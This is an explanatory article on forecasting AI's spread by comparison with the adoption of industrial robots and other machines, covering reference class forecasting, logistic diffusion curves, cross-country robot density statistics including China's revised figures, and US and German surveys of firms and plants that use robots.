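# Industrial robot adoption as a baseline for forecasting how fast AI spreads

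## What does it mean to forecast AI's spread from earlier machines?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users. Industrial robots, numerically controlled machine tools and computers each took decades to diffuse through firms and countries. Forecasters often use that record as a baseline for predicting how fast firms and workers will adopt artificial intelligence (AI), partly because AI has so little record of its own. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a paper on boom and bust in new technologies, lists only a handful of formal diffusion models built for AI. One study on that list, from a single US higher education institution, put adoption at 2.34 times the pace of the classical benchmarks.

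Forecasters disagree about how useful the record of earlier machines is for predicting AI's spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the figures each side cites. People who regard AI as a normal technology point out that US manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains from electric power two to four decades after factories first adopted it. People who expect a break with the past cite two faster examples. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Anthropic (2025), which sells AI models and so has a stake in the answer, reported that AI reached in two years adoption rates that took the internet about five. The electricity figure measures a delay in output and the ChatGPT figure counts users, so both could be correct.

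### The technologies

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable, multi-axis manipulator used in automated production, usually a jointed arm that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. ISO (2021), the international standards body, requires at least three programmable axes, or independent ways for the machine to slide or turn. IFR, the industry association that compiles the main international statistics, applies the same definition to yearly installations in around 40 countries (*Industrial robots*). Robots differ from older automation because they can be reprogrammed. Staff can change a robot's software so that it handles a different part, as IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains, whereas a transfer machine can do only the job it was built for. ISO's definition also excludes the gripper or welding gun at the end of the arm, so robot counts omit some of the equipment a factory must buy before the arm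 can do useful work.

Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut or shape metal. For most of their history, a machinist guided the cut by turning handwheels. With numerical control (NC), a program sets the cutter's path and speed. Early NC machines read the program from punched tape. Later machines, which use computer numerical control (CNC), have a built-in computer that lets an operator store and edit programs at the machine.

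Generative AI means models that produce text, code, images or other content. Developers train these models on very large collections of existing material, and users type requests in ordinary language. Most people use them over the internet, through a browser or software they already have, so a new user needs no new equipment and often pays nothing to start, which was never true of either of the factory machines.

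An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. If asked to fix a bug in a program, a chatbot suggests a correction, while an agent edits the files, runs the tests and keeps trying until they pass. Most current agents are built around a generative model, but a firm that uses one on its own systems has to give it access, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. A survey question about "using AI" can easily fail to distinguish agents from chatbots.

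### Reference class forecasting

The case for looking at older machines comes from the psychology of prediction. Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable. Reference class forecasting corrects for this by having the forecaster collect the outcomes of similar past cases (the reference class) before looking at the details of the new one.

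In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's favourite illustration, a failure of his own. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel each estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate was in that range, how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

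Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reduced the method to three steps: find a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. Kahneman and Tversky's original version has an extra correction for the forecaster's own knowledge, and it comes with a formula:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

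Here r is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If r is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on which class of technologies someone chooses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster expects AI to spread through firms in 10 years, and that forecasts of this sort are poor, with r at 0.3. The corrected forecast is 31 years if the class is factory machinery with an average of 40 years, but 11.4 years if the class is internet software with an average of 12 years. When predictability is low, the class average largely determines the corrected forecast, so a dispute about AI's speed easily becomes a dispute about which technologies AI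 resembles.

There is no formula for choosing a reference class. In a 2003 account quoted in the textbook chapter *The outside view*, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman imagined a chemical company planning an olefin plant around a new process. They thought that chemical plants of any kind built around new processes might be a better reference class than existing olefin plants, the obvious choice, because the novelty of the process could matter more than the product. The same reasoning could support comparing AI with robots, which also take over work from people, or with web software, which reaches users in a similar way.

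Evidence on the method is mostly favorable, but it comes from easier cases than AI. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles, most of them about project costs and schedules, and found that results were generally positive but depended on picking a suitable class. One study in the review drew on 420 completed Turkish public buildings. In another, the method beat its rivals only where past projects closely resembled the new one. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, so researchers had to propose a class of other projects of similar novelty and complexity. AI is closer to the fusion plant than to the Turkish buildings, and Flyvbjerg himself warned that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

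Robots, machine tools and computers are also only three cases, closer to an analogy than a distribution, and all three succeeded. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) list unclear criteria for selecting analogues and missing data on failed products among the recurring faults of forecasting by analogy. A class of famous machines can show how long success takes but not how likely it is. Kahneman's expert could report that 40% of teams gave up because his reference class included failures.

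Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their procedure "is very unlikely to predict an exceptional outcome", one beyond all previously observed values. This limitation matters more for AI than for book sales. They replied that a forecaster who tries to catch the few real exceptions will also predict many false ones. That is a good reason to start from older machines, but a weaker reason to keep relying on them once there are direct measurements of AI's own spread.

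### Three measures of spread

A forecast also needs a quantity to predict, and writers on diffusion use at least three. The share of users is the percentage of firms, plants, workers or people that use a technology at all. Depth of use is how much of a user's work or equipment the technology accounts for. Effect on output is the change in what the user produces or in the cost of producing it.

A firm can have a high share of AI users but little depth of use and little effect on output. At a hypothetical pump manufacturer with 1,000 employees, 900 use a chatbot for ten minutes each per week, mostly to tidy up emails. The share of users is 90%, and a survey of firms would count the company as an adopter. But total use is only 150 hours a week out of the 40,000 that all employees work, so the depth of use is under 0.4%. If the chatbot halves the time the emails take, it saves another 150 hours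 a week. That would raise output by less than 0.4% at best, and not at all if people spend the saved time writing longer emails.

Measuring robot adoption raises the same problem. If the firm owns one welding robot, it counts as a robot user, just like a car plant with a thousand. But its robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is only 10. Density measures depth, so it isn't comparable to the percentage of adults who have tried ChatGPT, which measures share.

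Much of the disagreement over how fast AI is spreading is about what to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects slow diffusion and holds that the proper benchmark is deep integration into the economy, because sign-ups are misleading. They also cite a randomised trial, published by the evaluation group METR in 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time than without them, but believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. The trial is no guide to what AI coding tools do now, because they have improved a great deal since, but it shows why a survey of satisfied users can't replace a measurement of output.

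### The logistic curve

The share of users usually follows an S-shape over time: slow while few people know the technology, fast once many users can show it to others, slow again when only reluctant or unsuitable users remain. The standard formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

P(t) is the share of users in year t, and K is the ceiling, the highest share the technology eventually reaches. The midpoint t0 is the year when the share reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the speed. In the early years, when P is far below K, P grows by a factor of about exp(b) a year, which means annual growth of about 65% for b = 0.5 and about 10.5% for b = 0.1.

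Forecasters often summarize a curve by the time it takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. On the logistic curve P = K/(1 + exp(−b(t − t0))), P reaches 10% of the ceiling K when the denominator equals 10, so exp(−b(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/b. It reaches 90% when the denominator equals 10/9, so exp(−b(t − t0)) = 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/b. The two dates are 2 ln(9)/b, or about 4.39/b, years apart. The climb therefore takes about 9 years if b = 0.5 and about 44 years if b = 0.1.

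The percentages here are percentages of the ceiling. If only 40% of firms will ever have a use for a technology, then a share of 20% is already the halfway mark. Early data give almost no indication of where the ceiling lies. For example, two technologies could both have b = 0.5, one with a ceiling of 20% and its midpoint in year 10, the other with a ceiling of 80% and its midpoint in year 12.8. In year 6 their shares are 2.4% and 2.6%, a gap that most surveys would miss. By year 20 they are at 20% and 78%. Vartanova and colleagues note that partial early data do not pin down the parameters of a diffusion curve, and this problem affects any attempt to fit such a curve to AI adoption.

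### When the clock starts

The midpoint t0 drops out of the 10-to-90 calculation, so the result does not depend on when anyone starts counting. Most comparisons instead count the years since a technology appeared, which requires a start date. A logistic curve cannot supply one because it never reaches zero. The choice of start date can change the count substantially. Starting at 1% of the ceiling rather than 10% adds 2.4/b years, which is about 5 years for b = 0.5 and 24 for b = 0.1.

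The adoption lag is the time from a technology's first availability to a given level of use, so it depends on the starting date. For industrial robots, that date is usually 1961, when General Motors began using the first factory robot, a Unimate arm, in a New Jersey die-casting plant. Its inventor, George Devol, had applied for the patent in 1954. Starting from the first product good enough for most users would give a later, debatable date, possibly 1974, when the Swedish company ASEA introduced an electric arm controlled by a microprocessor. If robots had reached a given level of use in 1990, the lag would be 36 years from the patent application, 29 from the first factory robot, or 16 from ASEA's arm.

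Generative AI also has several possible start dates. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an earlier text model, since 2020, and researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design that both products use, in 2017. ChatGPT was the version that people without technical training could use right away. Counting robots from 1961 and AI from November 2022 therefore compares a first product with a first popular product, and part of AI's apparent speed comes from this later start date.

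Matching equivalent milestones in the two histories changes which robot figures should be compared with today's AI figures. December 2026 is about nine and a half years after the transformer, and the same interval after Devol's patent application for the robot ends in 1964. Counting from the first products instead gives 1967, and counting from the first products good enough for wide use gives 1978. AI agents may need a still later starting point, because an agent that is good enough for a programmer may still be useless to a hospital's billing office.

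## How fast did industrial robots spread across countries?

Industrial robots spread quickly at first, then slowly, then quickly again. From 1974 to 1985, the number of robots per factory worker in six large industrial economies grew by almost half every year. After 1990, demand collapsed in Japan, which had more than half of the world's robots, and from 1995 to 2004 the world total rose by only about 3% a year. Then China began to buy robots in large numbers. Since 2018, the world total has grown by a little over 10% a year, and most of the increase has been in China.

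### From the first robot to 1985

General Motors was slow to find other uses for the Unimate, its new industrial robot. The first one, a 4,000-pound arm, moved red-hot door and window handles, according to *Happy Big 5-0, Robot*, a history in the trade magazine Assembly. Assembly reports that GM took six more years to put Unimates on spot welding and nine to build the first automated spot-welding line, which had 28 robots, at Lordstown, Ohio. Unimation, the manufacturer, also licensed its technology to Kawasaki in Japan, according to the Computer History Museum's *Putting Robots to Work*.

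The most useful early comparison of countries is *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987), from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. It covers eight countries that together had more than 90% of the robots in the developed market economies. In 1974, thirteen years after the first installation, the United States had 1,200 robots, Japan had 1,000, and the five European countries with data had fewer than 400 in total. By 1985, Japan had 93,000, the United States 20,000, West Germany 8,800 and the United Kingdom about 3,000.

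Bigger countries tend to have more robots because of their size, so Tani divided each country's robot count by its number of paid manufacturing employees. On that measure, Sweden led until 1980 and Japan from 1981. Tani left Sweden and Belgium out of the main analysis because their manufacturing workforces were so small, at a million or less, that one large company's purchases could move the national figure.

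### A common growth rate and a lag for each country

When Tani plotted the remaining six countries on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, the lines were roughly parallel. Japan was far above the rest, but everyone seemed to be climbing at a similar rate. Tani therefore fitted a single equation to all six at once:

log10(density) = A + a × (year − 1980) + b

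Density means robots per 1,000 manufacturing employees. The term A sets Japan's density in 1980, and a is the yearly growth that all six countries share. Each country other than Japan has its own adjustment, b, applied through a dummy variable that equals 1 for that country's observations and 0 for all others. Japan has no dummy, so each b measures a country's difference from Japan.

Tani estimated a at 0.1675 from 51 observations. Because the logarithm is to base 10, this means density grows by 47% a year (10^0.1675 ≈ 1.47) and doubles every 1.8 years.

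Each country's lag behind Japan can be calculated from its b term. For the United States, b was −0.7285, so American density was typically 10^−0.7285, or about 19%, of Japan's in the same year. Dividing 0.7285 by the shared growth rate, 0.1675, gives a lag of 4.3 years, the time the United States would need at that rate to reach Japan's density from that year. For the United Kingdom, b was −1.25, so its density was typically under 6% of Japan's and its lag was 7.5 years.

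| Country | Robots, 1974 | Robots, 1984 | Robots per 10,000 employees, 1984 | Estimated lag behind Japan (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,000 | 67,300 | 55.5 | – |
| United States | 1,200 | 14,550 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| West Germany | 130 | 6,600 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Italy | 90 | 2,585 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| France | 30 | 2,750 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 2,623 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

The equation fits well, accounting for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of density (R² = 0.96). But it assumes the same growth rate for all six countries, which fits the United States poorly. American robot numbers grew by about 19% a year from 1974 to 1980 and by about 43% a year from 1980 to 1985. Tani called the slower period a "slowdown of robotization". In the table, West Germany had a higher density than the United States in 1984 but a longer estimated lag, because the American figure averages a small gap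 in 1974 with a much larger one in 1984. By 1985 the United States had only reached the density that Japan passed between 1979 and 1980, so it was then more than five years behind.

A single lag per country also leaves out large differences between uses. Japan had more than twice the European density of welding robots, and more than twenty times the density of assembly robots in other countries. At 47% growth a year, a twofold gap is a lag of 1.8 years and a twentyfold gap is a lag of nearly eight. Japan had found a second large market for robots, in assembly, while most other countries were still expanding in their first. Assembly made up about 40% of Japanese robot shipments from 1982 to 1985, mostly in electronics, compared with roughly 10% of robots elsewhere. European robots mainly welded cars.

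The lags between countries did not stay constant either. By Tani's estimate, the United States should have reached Japan's 1985 robot density in about 1989, but it was still slightly short fifteen years later. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a release from the United Nations commission that then compiled robot statistics with IFR, put American density at 69 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Japan had passed that level by 1985, so the lag had grown from an estimated four years to nearly twenty.

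### The slump in Japan

Worldwide sales peaked in 1990 at about 81,000 robots, and Japan bought about 60,000 of them, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000). A recession followed, and world sales fell to 54,000 by 1993. Japanese factories also began to scrap the robots they had bought in the boom. They retired as many as 20,000 in 1994, so about two thirds of the robots they bought that year only replaced old ones. Japan's stock of robots peaked at 413,000 in 1997 and fell to 361,000 by the end of 2001, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe* (2003).

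Japan had so many of the world's robots that its slump pulled down the world growth rate. *News from the International Federation of Robotics* (1996) estimated that the world had 650,000 robots at the end of 1995, nearly 60% of them in Japan. UNECE counted 848,000 at the end of 2004, which is growth of 3% a year. Outside Japan the stock grew by about 7% a year, which is still far below 47%.

The figures for 1990, 2000 and 2010 are less certain. No more than about 500,000 robots can have been in operation at the end of 1990, because only 420,000 to 500,000 had been sold by then. That range comes from *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, which reports sales of about 1,020,000 robots by the end of 1998 and gives yearly figures that imply 520,000 to 600,000 of them were sold after 1990. The figure for 2000 must be close to 750,000, since *World survey reports boom in robot investment* gives 743,000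 for the end of 1999 and the UN count two years later was 757,000. For 2010, *IFR all time high for industrial robots*, published by the American robot industry's trade association, A3, gives a density of about 50 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide. If the world had 200 to 260 million manufacturing employees, that makes 1.0 to 1.3 million robots.

| End of year | Industrial robots in operation worldwide |
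|---|---|
| 1990 | at most 500,000 (estimate) |
| 1995 | 650,000 |
| 2000 | about 750,000 |
| 2004 | 848,000 |
| 2010 | 1.0 to 1.3 million (estimate) |
| 2018 | under 2.5 million |
| 2025 | 5 million |

Growth in the world's stock of industrial robots slowed in the 1990s, as it would near the ceiling of a logistic curve, but the stock is now more than seven times as large as it was then. The spread of robots therefore doesn't fit a logistic curve, or at least not a single one.

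### The boom in China

The latest count, from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), is 5 million robots operating in factories at the end of 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Doubling in seven years requires average growth of 10.4% a year (2^(1/7) − 1).

Tani's 47% is the growth rate of robot density in six countries, whereas the 10.4% is the growth rate of the number of robots in the world. Density also rises when factories lay people off, even if nobody buys a robot. In the United Kingdom, manufacturing employment fell by 30% between 1974 and 1985, so density multiplied by 86 while the number of robots multiplied by 60. The distinction hardly matters for Japan, where manufacturing employment rose by only 3%. Adjusting for employment would not come close to explaining the gap between 47% and 10%. The number of robots in the world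 now takes about four times as long to double as density did in the six countries during Tani's period.

Anyone who uses robots as a baseline for AI has to choose a period, because growth was 47% a year in the early years, 3% in the decade after 1995, and 10% in the most recent seven years. AI is early in its diffusion, which is a reason to compare it with the robots of the 1970s. However, that early period began thirteen years after the first factory robot, and Tani's sample included only rich countries.

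China was not in the sample. It had 7,096 industrial robots in 2004, fewer than Sweden, and 349,470 at the end of 2016, the year it overtook Japan, according to *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, a table from Japan's robot association (JARA). China's stock grew by an average of 38% a year over those twelve years, starting three decades after Japan's boom. In 2017 it grew by 43%, almost as fast as the stock in Tani's six countries had. It reached about 2 million in 2024, or 43.5% of the world's robots, according to Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook.

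Factories worldwide installed 603,000 robots in 2025, according to Popa (2026), *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%*. That was 11% more than in 2024, but Chinese factories, which installed 354,000, accounted for nearly all of the increase. Factories in all other countries installed about 249,000, compared with 247,000 the year before.

Installations fell in most of the older markets, by 19% in Japan, 8% in Germany, 11% in Italy, 8% in France and 15% in Spain, according to IFR. Japan installed 36,219 robots, slightly fewer than the 36,563 it installed in 1995, though the earlier count used a wider definition. In the United States, however, installations rose 12% to almost 38,500, and the country overtook Japan as the second-largest market. Samantha Mou, a market analyst interviewed in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*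 (Demaitre, 2026), described a "two-speed" market, in which countries with few robots per worker add them faster than countries with many. The growth in robot stocks fits that description, at about 21% a year in China and a little over 6% in the rest of the world from 2018 to 2024.

### How much did Chinese policy contribute?

IFR president Jane Heffner attributes China's success to the national robotics strategy China began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The strategy's current version is part of the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan and directs Chinese AI research towards physical uses such as robots.

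It is hard to credit the strategy with the take-off, because rapid growth began before it. China's robot stock grew by nearly 39% a year from 2004 to 2015, before the strategy existed, and by about 26% a year from 2015 to 2024. Chinese factories already had about a quarter of a million robots when the strategy began. The slower growth afterward doesn't show that the policy failed, since percentage growth usually slows as a stock gets larger, and it might have slowed much more without the policy. China also had a very large manufacturing sector in the industries that buy robots. Electronics makers installed 96,400 in 2025, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700.

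Policy may have had more effect on who makes the robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of their home market in 2024 and 55% in 2025, when foreign suppliers' sales grew faster than theirs. One would expect a strategy that emphasises technological self-reliance to produce a large domestic industry, but there is no comparable country without such a strategy, so nobody can say how much of the industry would have developed anyway.

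The source also warrants some caution, because the robot industry would like governments to believe that national robotics strategies work. Popa notes that IFR's members include robot makers and that Heffner is a vice president at one of them, Teradyne Robotics. The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) reports that A3 is asking the US Congress for such a strategy, with tax incentives and a federal robotics office.

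### Density, and the fall in China's figure

China leads in installations partly because of its size. The ranking by robot density, which adjusts for size, is very different. The 2024 figures come from IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, and the 1985 and 2004 figures come from Tani and UNECE.

| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 1985 | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
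| South Korea | – | 144 | 1,220 |
| Germany (West Germany in 1985) | 12 | 162 | 449 |
| Japan | 75 | 329 | 446 |
| United States | 10 | 69 | 307 |
| China | – | – | 166 |
| World | – | – | 132 |

South Korea has about one robot for every eight manufacturing employees, mainly because electronics and cars, the two industries that use the most robots, make up so much of its economy. It had fewer robots per worker than Germany in 2004 and now has nearly three times as many as Germany. Japan's density rose by only about a third over the same twenty years. That comparison is unreliable, because the 2004 counts for Japan and South Korea still included simpler machines.

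In April 2026, IFR revised China's 2024 robot density from 567, the figure Müller gave, to 166, and China dropped from third place in the world to twenty-second. IFR had earlier published figures of 392 for 2022 and 470 for 2023. *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (IFR, 2024) gave the 2023 figure and announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan.

China's robot density fell only because the employment count changed. The number of robots stayed at about 2 million, which implies 36 million manufacturing employees at the old density and 122 million at the new one. The world figures are consistent with this. IFR cut world density for 2024 from 177 to 132, which implies an extra 90 million workers worldwide, and China's revision accounts for 86 million of them. The densities of South Korea, Germany and Japan did not change.

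IFR says only that it used updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The blogger ameliakmichael had already found the likely mistake in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. IFR's old worker count matched the official category "urban non-private units", which had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. That category leaves out rural and private companies, which by then employed most of China's factory workers. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and 18 million self-employed, which together nearly match IFR's new figure of 122 million.

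The blogger's estimate of 167 nearly matches IFR's 166, but partly by luck, because it was for 2023 and left out the self-employed. The same method would give a density of about 193 for 2024. By either count, China has fewer robots per worker than the United States, and the widely repeated claim that it had overtaken Germany and Japan was wrong.

The revision also changes China's apparent lag behind Japan. With the revised count of 122 million workers, China would have had about 29 robots per 10,000 workers in 2016, a density Japan reached in 1982 or 1983, more than thirty years earlier. With the old count of 36 million, China would have had 97, more than Japan had reached by 1985, so the lag would have been at most thirty years. Either lag is several times longer than the four to eight years that Tani found among rich countries. This is a reason not to assume that AI will spread worldwide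 as fast as it does in a few rich countries.

### What counts as a robot, and for how long?

The other main faults in the statistics are in the robot counts, and Japan's are the worst. Its robot association used to count as robots both manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence machines, which repeat one set of movements. Other countries treated both as ordinary automatic machines. Tani removed them from the Japanese data, but the 93,000 for 1985 still includes variable-sequence robots, a simple type whose steps an operator can change. Shipments of the more advanced types from 1978 to 1985 totaled only 65,513. Using that number lowers Japan's 1985 density from 75 to 53, and its lead over the United States from about seven times to about five.

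The UN figures for the 1990s were compiled less carefully than Tani's and included every type of Japanese robot. Japan then adopted a narrower definition, and Müller warns of a break in the Japanese series between 2000 and 2001. Recorded Japanese sales fell by nearly 40% between those years, from almost 47,000 robots to 28,400. The UN's statisticians described the market at the time as plummeting. There was a recession, but the narrower definition may also explain some of the fall.

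Outside Japan, nobody counts the robots in use, so IFR estimates the stock by adding up the last twelve years of installations, which assumes that every robot runs for exactly twelve years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that fifteen years might be more realistic. Using that figure would have raised the estimated world stock in 2004 from 848,000 to 1.12 million, or by about a third. The twelve-year assumption could now overstate the stock, because IFR expects the cheap robots that have become common in recent years to last less than five years.

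Installation counts are also inexact. Some suppliers report shipments, so a robot can enter the statistics while it is still in a warehouse, or be counted in the wrong country if a dealer exports it. Some published tables also appear to contain errors. JARA lists 300,197 robots in South Korea for both 2018 and 2019, although Korean factories were installing about 31,000 a year.

Assuming the wrong service life distorts growth rates less than totals when sales grow steadily, but China's sales did not grow steadily. Its stock rose by about 150,000 robots in 2017 alone, and under the twelve-year rule every robot from that year will drop out of the count in 2029, whether or not it still works. IFR's count for China will then grow more slowly even if Chinese factories keep buying robots at the same rate.

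## How many factories and firms use robots?

The number of robots in a country is a poor guide to how many of its factories use them, because a few large plants own most of the robots. In Germany in 2018, the top 5% of robot-using plants had more than half of all the robots, according to Deng, Pluempe and Stegmaier (2020), so the average plant in that group owned at least 19 times as many as the average plant in the other 95%. If only the biggest car plants bought more robots, the country's total would rise quickly while the share of factories with a robot stayed the same.

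Counting robot users requires a survey of firms or plants. In recent surveys, about 2% of all US firms and between 6% and 11% of factories in the United States and Germany had robots. But robot users tend to be large, so the share of workers at firms or plants with robots is several times higher.

### US firms

The main source on US firms is the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. In 2019 the bureau asked more than 300,000 firms, in every sector, whether they had used robots or four other technologies between 2016 and 2018, and about 69% responded. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) weights the answers to represent all US employers and estimates that 2.0% of firms used robots and that these firms employed 15.7% of all workers. Within manufacturing, 8.7% of firms used robots, and they employed 45.1% of the workers.

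The same survey answers can therefore support a figure of 2% or 45%. The low figure is a share of firms, so a two-person law office counts as much as a car company. The high figure is a share of workers. It leaves out law offices and counts everyone at the car company, including its accountants, as working for a robot user, so it does not measure how many people work alongside a robot. The survey also used a wider definition than the international robot statistics, because it included robots in service businesses.

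Robot use rises steeply with firm size. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, the official table from the same survey, 1.2% of firms with one to four employees used robots, compared with 26% of firms with 25,000 or more. The 26% figure is probably too low, since 38% of those very large firms answered "don't know". Excluding those answers, as Acemoglu and colleagues did in their own calculations, raises it to 42%. Part of the difference arises because the smallest firms are mostly in trades that have no use for robots, so Acemoglu and colleagues also ranked firms by size within narrow industries. The largest 1% of firms were still three times as likely to use robots as firms just above the middle of the ranking (5.1% against 1.7%).

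The share of firms with robots does not seem to have grown since. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a Body Problem blog post on the 2023 round of the survey, puts it at 1.3% of all firms and 8.3% of manufacturers. The fairer comparison for all firms is probably the earlier figure of 1.8%, which has the "don't know" answers left in. The Census Bureau (2025) describes robot adoption as "relatively steady" between 2016 and 2022.

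A low share could mean that robots still have room to spread or that they are already near their ceiling. In the 2023 round, 71% of all firms and 55% of manufacturers said that robots were not applicable to their business. Taken literally, this means that at most 45% of manufacturers could use robots, and the 8.3% that do are less than a fifth of that group. But firms were judging the robots on sale at the time, and some may have meant only that a robot would cost too much to install. The Body Problem calculates that, among firms that thought robots applied to them, about one in five of the smallest used one, compared with about four in five of the largest. The second figure is rough because few firms are that large.

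### US factories

A survey of firms counts a firm with several factories as a single user, even if only one factory has a robot. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of individual plants instead. The Annual Survey of Manufactures goes to about 50,000 plants a year, and from 2018 the Census Bureau used it to ask how many robots each plant had in operation, how many it had bought and what it had spent on them. In 2018, 9.8% of plants had robots, and those plants employed 22.5% of manufacturing workers. In 2019 the figures were 11.1% and 25.7%.

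These shares of workers are about half the 45.1% from the survey of firms. If a company has ten plants with 500 workers each and uses robots in one, the survey of firms counts all 5,000 workers as working for a firm with robots, while the survey of plants counts only the 500 at that plant. This difference in counting is probably the main reason for the gap, although the two surveys also defined robots differently and covered different periods.

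Some of the gap is error. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at single-plant firms that had answered both surveys, so the firm and the plant were the same. Of these, 10.3% reported robots in both surveys, 9.9% only in the firm survey, and 3.8% only in the plant survey. Fewer than half of the firms that ever reported a robot did so both times. A few may have bought or scrapped one between surveys, but with this much disagreement, the rise from 9.8% to 11.1% in one year is weak evidence of growth.

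Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that plant size mattered more to robot use than any other plant or owner characteristic they tested. About 3% of plants with fewer than 20 workers had robots, compared with 8% to 9% of those with 20 to 99, just under 20% of those with 100 to 249, and 26% to 29% of those with 250 or more. Plant age made almost no difference. Large plants have more production lines and so more places to put a robot, but that can't fully explain the gap, because they also had more robots per worker.

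Robots are also concentrated in a few places. The 10% of urban areas with the most robots had over 77% of the total, and half of all urban areas had almost none. This is only partly because some industries cluster in certain places. Among plants that make vehicles and other transport equipment, an average of 39% used robots in the top quarter of states, compared with less than 1% in the bottom quarter.

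The most recent plant figures come from the 2022 Economic Census. According to *The Body Problem*, 6.4% of manufacturing plants had robots, and these plants employed a quarter of manufacturing workers. Robots were present in 1.6% of plants with five workers or fewer and 41% of those with 1,000 or more. In transport equipment, 15% of plants had robots, and they employed 49% of the industry's workers. The Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* (2025) reports a 60% response rate and notes that these experimental tables may not meet all the bureau's quality standards.

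The fall in the share of plants with robots, from 11.1% in 2019 to 6.4% in 2022, more likely reflects a change in coverage than factories giving up their robots. The earlier survey left out about 187,000 of the country's 289,000 plants because they were too small to receive a form. If 11.1% of the other 102,000 had robots and none of the excluded plants did, about 11,300 plants had robots, or 3.9% of the total. If the excluded plants used robots at the 1.6% rate found among the smallest plants in 2022, the 2019 share would still be only about 5%. On equal coverage, the share of plants with robots may well have risen. The share of workers at plants with robots hardly changed, which is consistent with the excluded plants employing few people.

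| Who was counted | Period | Share with robots | Share of workers at those firms or plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US firms | 2016–18 | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| US manufacturing firms | 2016–18 | 8.7% | 45.1% |
| US manufacturing plants, without the smallest | 2018 | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| US manufacturing plants, without the smallest | 2019 | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| US manufacturing plants | 2022 | 6.4% | about 25% |
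| All German plants | 2018 | 1.55% | – |
| German manufacturing plants | 2018 | 8.22% | – |

In Michigan, the centre of the US car industry, robot adoption looks much higher when measured by workers than by factories. In 2019, 18.5% of the state's factories had robots, but those factories employed 39.5% of its manufacturing workers, according to *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022), a note from the technology think tank ITIF.

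### Other countries

The German figures come from the IAB Establishment Panel, a national survey of workplaces. *Micro Data on Robots from the IAB Establishment Panel* (Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2022) describes the section the survey added in 2019 on the number and type of robots in each plant. Germany has about 50% more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, but a similar share of its factories use them. The two countries' surveys differ too much in coverage for a precise comparison, but they suggest that Germany leads mainly because German factories that use robots have more of them than American ones do.

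Spain has a much longer record. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, followed manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 through a yearly survey of about 1,900 firms. They found that firms that already performed better were more likely to adopt robots, so a forecaster who expects the remaining firms to follow at the same pace is assuming that weaker firms will behave like stronger ones. The survey doesn't record how many robots each firm has, as *Robot Adoption at German Plants* points out, so it can show what share of firms use robots but not how heavily they use them.

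Where no suitable survey exists, researchers have used customs records. For France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo combined data on robot imports with firms' detailed accounts. Import records alone tend to understate the number of users because they miss firms that bought robots from a domestic manufacturer or through a dealer.

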